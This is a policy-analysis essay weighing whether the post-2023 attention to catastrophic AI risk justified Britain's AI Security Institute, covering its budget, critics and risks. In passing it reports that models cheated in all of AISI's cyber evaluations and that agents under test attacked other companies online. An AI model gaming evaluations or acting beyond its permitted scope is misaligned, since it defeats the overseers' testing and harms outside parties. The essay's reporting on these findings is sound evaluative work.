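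## Was the result in proportion to the attention spent on creating it?

In Britain, the result was probably in proportion to the attention, because the attention of 2023 led to a working testing team about three years before events would have forced the government to build one. The institutes spent far less money than companies spend on AI, and they have done little documented harm. The most serious possible drawback, which is harder to measure, is that ministers have pointed to AISI when people asked them for a law.

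### What the attention was

"Attention" here means the time that politicians, officials and journalists gave to the dangers of advanced AI. It rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and public warnings then turned it towards catastrophic risks. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had met Sunak in Downing Street six days earlier.

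Sunak then spent a lot of his own time on the subject, hosting the Bletchley summit and interviewing Elon Musk as part of it. Journalists followed him closely and gave him mixed reviews. The Week's *Rishi Sunak’s gambit* quotes a Times writer who saw a government showing real leadership. It also quotes The Economist, which welcomed Sunak's "vim" but doubted his plan to make Britain a global hub.

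All this takes attention away from other work, because attention is limited. A prime minister can host only so many summits, and officials who are setting up an institute have less time to draft a bill. Warnings may also lose their force if people hear them for years and see no disaster.

### What else the attention could have bought

A House of Lords committee asked Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, about the government's shift towards safety. He replied that "so much of our effort" had gone into the Taskforce, the institute and the Bletchley summit, according to the transcript published by UK Parliament.

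Critics disagree about what the British government should have done instead. The Lords communications committee wanted more effort on commercial opportunities and on near-term security and social risks. According to SCL, a publisher for technology lawyers, it warned that Britain would lose influence and depend on foreign technology if it took a narrow view of AI safety. MPs on the science committee were more worried about existing regulators, which had received £10 million for their work on AI. Tech Monitor reported that the committee called this "clearly insufficient". The Taskforce had been promised ten times as much, though not all of it was for safety. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, also complained that regulators had too little money compared with the big developers, according to Computer Weekly.

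The attention probably could not have produced binding rules in 2023, although the most common complaint is that it could have. The government's AI white paper that March relied on existing regulators and proposed no new AI law, and Camrose conceded that its tone had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety. Without the warnings, ministers would more likely have carried on with that plan than written a stricter one. The Bletchley summit did not stop legislators who wanted a law, since the European Union reached political agreement on its existing draft a month later.

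The complaint is stronger for later years. In October 2025 a parliamentarian asked the government to assess how mandatory testing before release would affect the risk to the public. Narayan began the reply, published by Parallel Parliament, by saying that AISI already tested models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". Ritchie also reports, and rejects, the argument that Britain doesn't need to regulate models because AISI already provides the protection.

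But Narayan had other reasons to avoid a law. At the Labour conference in September 2026, he claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centres to build one and its copyright law made the training illegal. So he saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer who thought this overstated the law, since a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued but is not forbidden to train. Since Narayan was willing to rely on such a disputed argument, he would probably have resisted a bill even without AISI's help.

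#### Did the warnings start a race?

People who warn that AI could become immensely powerful also tell investors and governments that it could be immensely valuable. For example, Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to accelerate it. Altman credited him with helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI, both before 2023.

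Governments have also mixed the two messages. The US Senate held a series of forums on AI in 2023, and the senators' 2024 report led with a proposal to spend at least $32 billion a year on "AI innovation". According to *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, by the blogger Zvi, existential risk took up only part of the last two forums, while AI's benefits and its more ordinary harms had three each. The proposal is therefore better evidence that attention to AI in general leads to calls for spending than that attention to catastrophe does.

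Britain's Taskforce had "sovereign" capability among its aims before it had much to do with safety. In the statement on renaming AISI the *AI Security Institute*, the minister called on democracies to rally together "to maintain our leadership in AI". Ministers clearly saw safety and competition as parts of one policy. It is much less clear that the warnings made them compete harder, because ChatGPT had already given governments and investors a commercial reason to do so.

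### About 5,000 to one

The Associated Press put the US centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. In 2025, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on data centres, equipment and other capital projects, according to Tom's Hardware.

$410 billion ÷ $80 million ≈ 5,100

At that rate, the four companies spent as much as AISI's annual budget about every 1 hour and 45 minutes. The New York Times reports £360 million (about $480 million) for AISI over several years, an amount the companies would have spent in a little over ten hours.

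The New York Times makes the same comparison without calculating a ratio, writing that global investment in AI safety "has paled" against the sums spent on building and selling AI. But the ratio doesn't show that AISI is too small. Most of the $410 billion paid for buildings and chips, many of them for serving customers, and a tester doesn't need to own a data centre to find a jailbreak. If the four companies doubled their spending next year, the ratio would double without making AISI's tests any less useful.

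With more money, AISI could run more attempts at its most expensive tests or raise its pay ceiling. It could not buy guaranteed access to models or the power to make a developer act on a finding, which were the things it most obviously lacked in 2026. Money is a much more plausible limit for the US centre, whose whole budget would pay for only a few dozen specialists.

Safety regulators in other industries are a fairer comparison than data centres. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated in 2024 that an established safety regime typically costs more than £100 million a year to run. AISI's £66 million is about two-thirds of that. American regulators are much larger:

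| Body | Approximate annual budget | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US centre | $10 million | Testing and guidance |
| AISI | $88 million | Testing, research and grants |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $1 billion | Licensing and inspecting reactors and other nuclear sites |
| Federal Aviation Administration, safety office | Over $1 billion | Certifying aircraft, airlines and pilots |
| Food and Drug Administration | $7 billion | Medicines, and also food, medical devices and tobacco |

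The last three are rounded figures for the mid-2020s. These bodies cost more partly because they license thousands of products or people, inspect sites and take companies to court. AISI does none of this, and the models it tests come from a handful of companies. Its budget is therefore respectable for a laboratory but would be small for a regulator. If the government gave AISI a regulator's duties, it would need more money, which the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests raising by charging the industry, as regulators of medicines and finance do.

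### Could an institute make things worse?

An institute could speed up AI development by drawing attention to what models can do. After AISI published its results on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She was referring to AISI's testing, but a foreign minister who reads that a model can take over a company network may also decide that his country needs such a model.

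AISI has done little to advertise AI models so far. Anthropic had already announced the model, and AISI had kept most of its earlier results private or published them without naming the models.

AISI's July 2026 comparison of open-weight models is more worrying because it gave the price of a simulated attack with named models. An attacker could use that information to choose a model, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. But defenders need the same information, and the prices were already public.

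AISI's work on elicitation could speed up AI development too. In November 2024 it offered a bounty for new agent scaffolds, and it has since published a protocol for elicitation experiments. It also interviewed experts about what stops AI from automating most cognitive work and published their main points, which a developer could use as a list of problems to solve.

Any developer can use this work to build a better product. But AISI's contribution to developers' progress is probably very small, because developers have far more staff and computing power than AISI and were already trying hard to improve their agents, which customers pay for. Without elicitation, AISI's tests would also understate the danger.

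#### Reassurance

The UK government says it published AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report partly to build trust in AI, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that more trust would speed up AI adoption across the economy. If an institute made people trust AI more than they should, it could therefore increase both the use of unsafe systems and the revenue that funds the next ones.

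Deepak P. (2024) raises a similar concern in *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic*. He argues that governments and corporations dominate discussion of AI safety, and that it may give exploitative systems "a veneer of safety".

Reading AISI's findings should make someone trust AI less. The institute has reported jailbreaks in every system it attacked and cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and in May 2026 it warned that AI systems might become harder to oversee. False reassurance is a greater danger for people who hear only that a government institute tested a model, and no published measurement shows how many such people there are.

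#### Staff and accidents

AISI could also train people who then leave to build AI. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, is founding an AI company in San Francisco, according to CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations. Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, took a lobbying role at Anthropic. Two cases don't establish a pattern, and most of the documented moves among AISI's senior staff have been from developers into government.

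AISI's testing incident of July 2026 is the clearest case of an institute risking harm. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. AISI knows of no real-world harm, but people outside the test faced a risk they had not agreed to.

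Pinsent Masons also reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' tools. It is hard to believe that AISI would take part in one, because it had to pause its riskiest cyber tests for about two months and explain itself to Parliament.

### Four verdicts

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think founding AISI looks like a "more shrewd bet with each passing day". In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026), Cavanaugh and Singer call AISI the anchor of Britain's influence over how the world governs AI. They cite its early access to Mythos and its role in bringing together over 100 experts for the International AI Safety Report. In *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* (2026), Olson argues that Britain is better placed than the United States to oversee AI.

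Some of the praise goes too far. Both Cavanaugh articles link AISI to a British AI assurance industry with 12,500 jobs. But the government published that count only a year after AISI opened, and at least two of the organisations that Cavanaugh and Camilleri name, GovAI and Faculty, are older than AISI. CEPA's article claims that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. But by OpenAI's own account, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks at the end of that project. The CEPA article's author held a fellowship funded under the name of Google, one of the companies AISI tests.

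Others think the institutes are useful but too small or too slow. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, who helped arrange a visit by Jade Leung, praised AISI as a template but told The New York Times that governments were "losing pace every day". Leung said the speed of the technology compared with government's kept her up at night.

The Ada Lovelace Institute sees AISI's lack of power as the problem. It argued in 2024 that a testing regime is meaningful only if a public body can also refuse to approve a product. By July 2026 it credited AISI with world-class technical capacity, but still found AISI disconnected from regulatory action and called for a dedicated regulator, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* warns that voluntary cooperation may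 also reduce the appetite for effective regulation. It also gives the best reply, that an institute can work closely with companies precisely because another body has the power to punish them, but Britain has no such body.

The harshest critics see the whole effort as publicity for developers. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) objected to world leaders giving the Bletchley summit legitimacy. It also criticized Sunak's choice of Musk, whom it accused of ignoring safety engineers at his own companies. The Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk that large companies would capture their regulators.

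#### How much would have come anyway?

These verdicts depend on how much of the attention would have followed ChatGPT even without the open letters and the summit. Nobody can measure that share, so the table compares two extremes.

| Verdict | If 90% would have come anyway | If 10% would have come anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Shrewd early investment | Weaker: Britain gained only a head start | Stronger: Britain would have had no institute |
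| Useful but too small | Weaker: ministers can add money later | Stronger: they wasted a rare chance |
| Substitute for regulation | Stronger: pressure for a law was coming | Weaker: there would have been no law either |
| Publicity for developers | Weaker: they were already famous | Stronger: the warnings made them famous |

The evidence suggests that the share varied by year. Ministers announced the Taskforce in April 2023, before the statement on extinction and the Downing Street meeting, so they were already interested in AI. They were less interested in catastrophe at first, and the warnings probably explain much of their later shift towards it. But the warnings weren't the only source of the idea for an institute. In June, five months before Bletchley, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) proposed a national laboratory to test and control AI.

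By 2026, AI safety was drawing attention without a summit. Breese attributes the pressure on Burnham's government to an Anthropic researcher's resignation and to reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry after whistleblower testimony and resignations. All of this would probably have happened even if AISI had never existed.

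Britain took about ten months to go from announcing the Taskforce to testing unreleased models. If it had waited for Mythos in April 2026 and moved at the same speed, it would have started testing in about February 2027, too late for Mythos, GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. It would also have had to recruit AI researchers when they were far more expensive than in 2023. The head start from acting in 2023 is the best argument that the attention was worthwhile, and it holds even if 90% of the attention would have come eventually.

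The same assumption strengthens the complaint about regulation, because pressure for a frontier AI law did come and Britain still doesn't have one. But although AISI has made this delay easier for ministers to defend, it is unlikely to be the main cause. The United States has no such federal law either, and its centre was too weak and quiet to give Congress much of an excuse.
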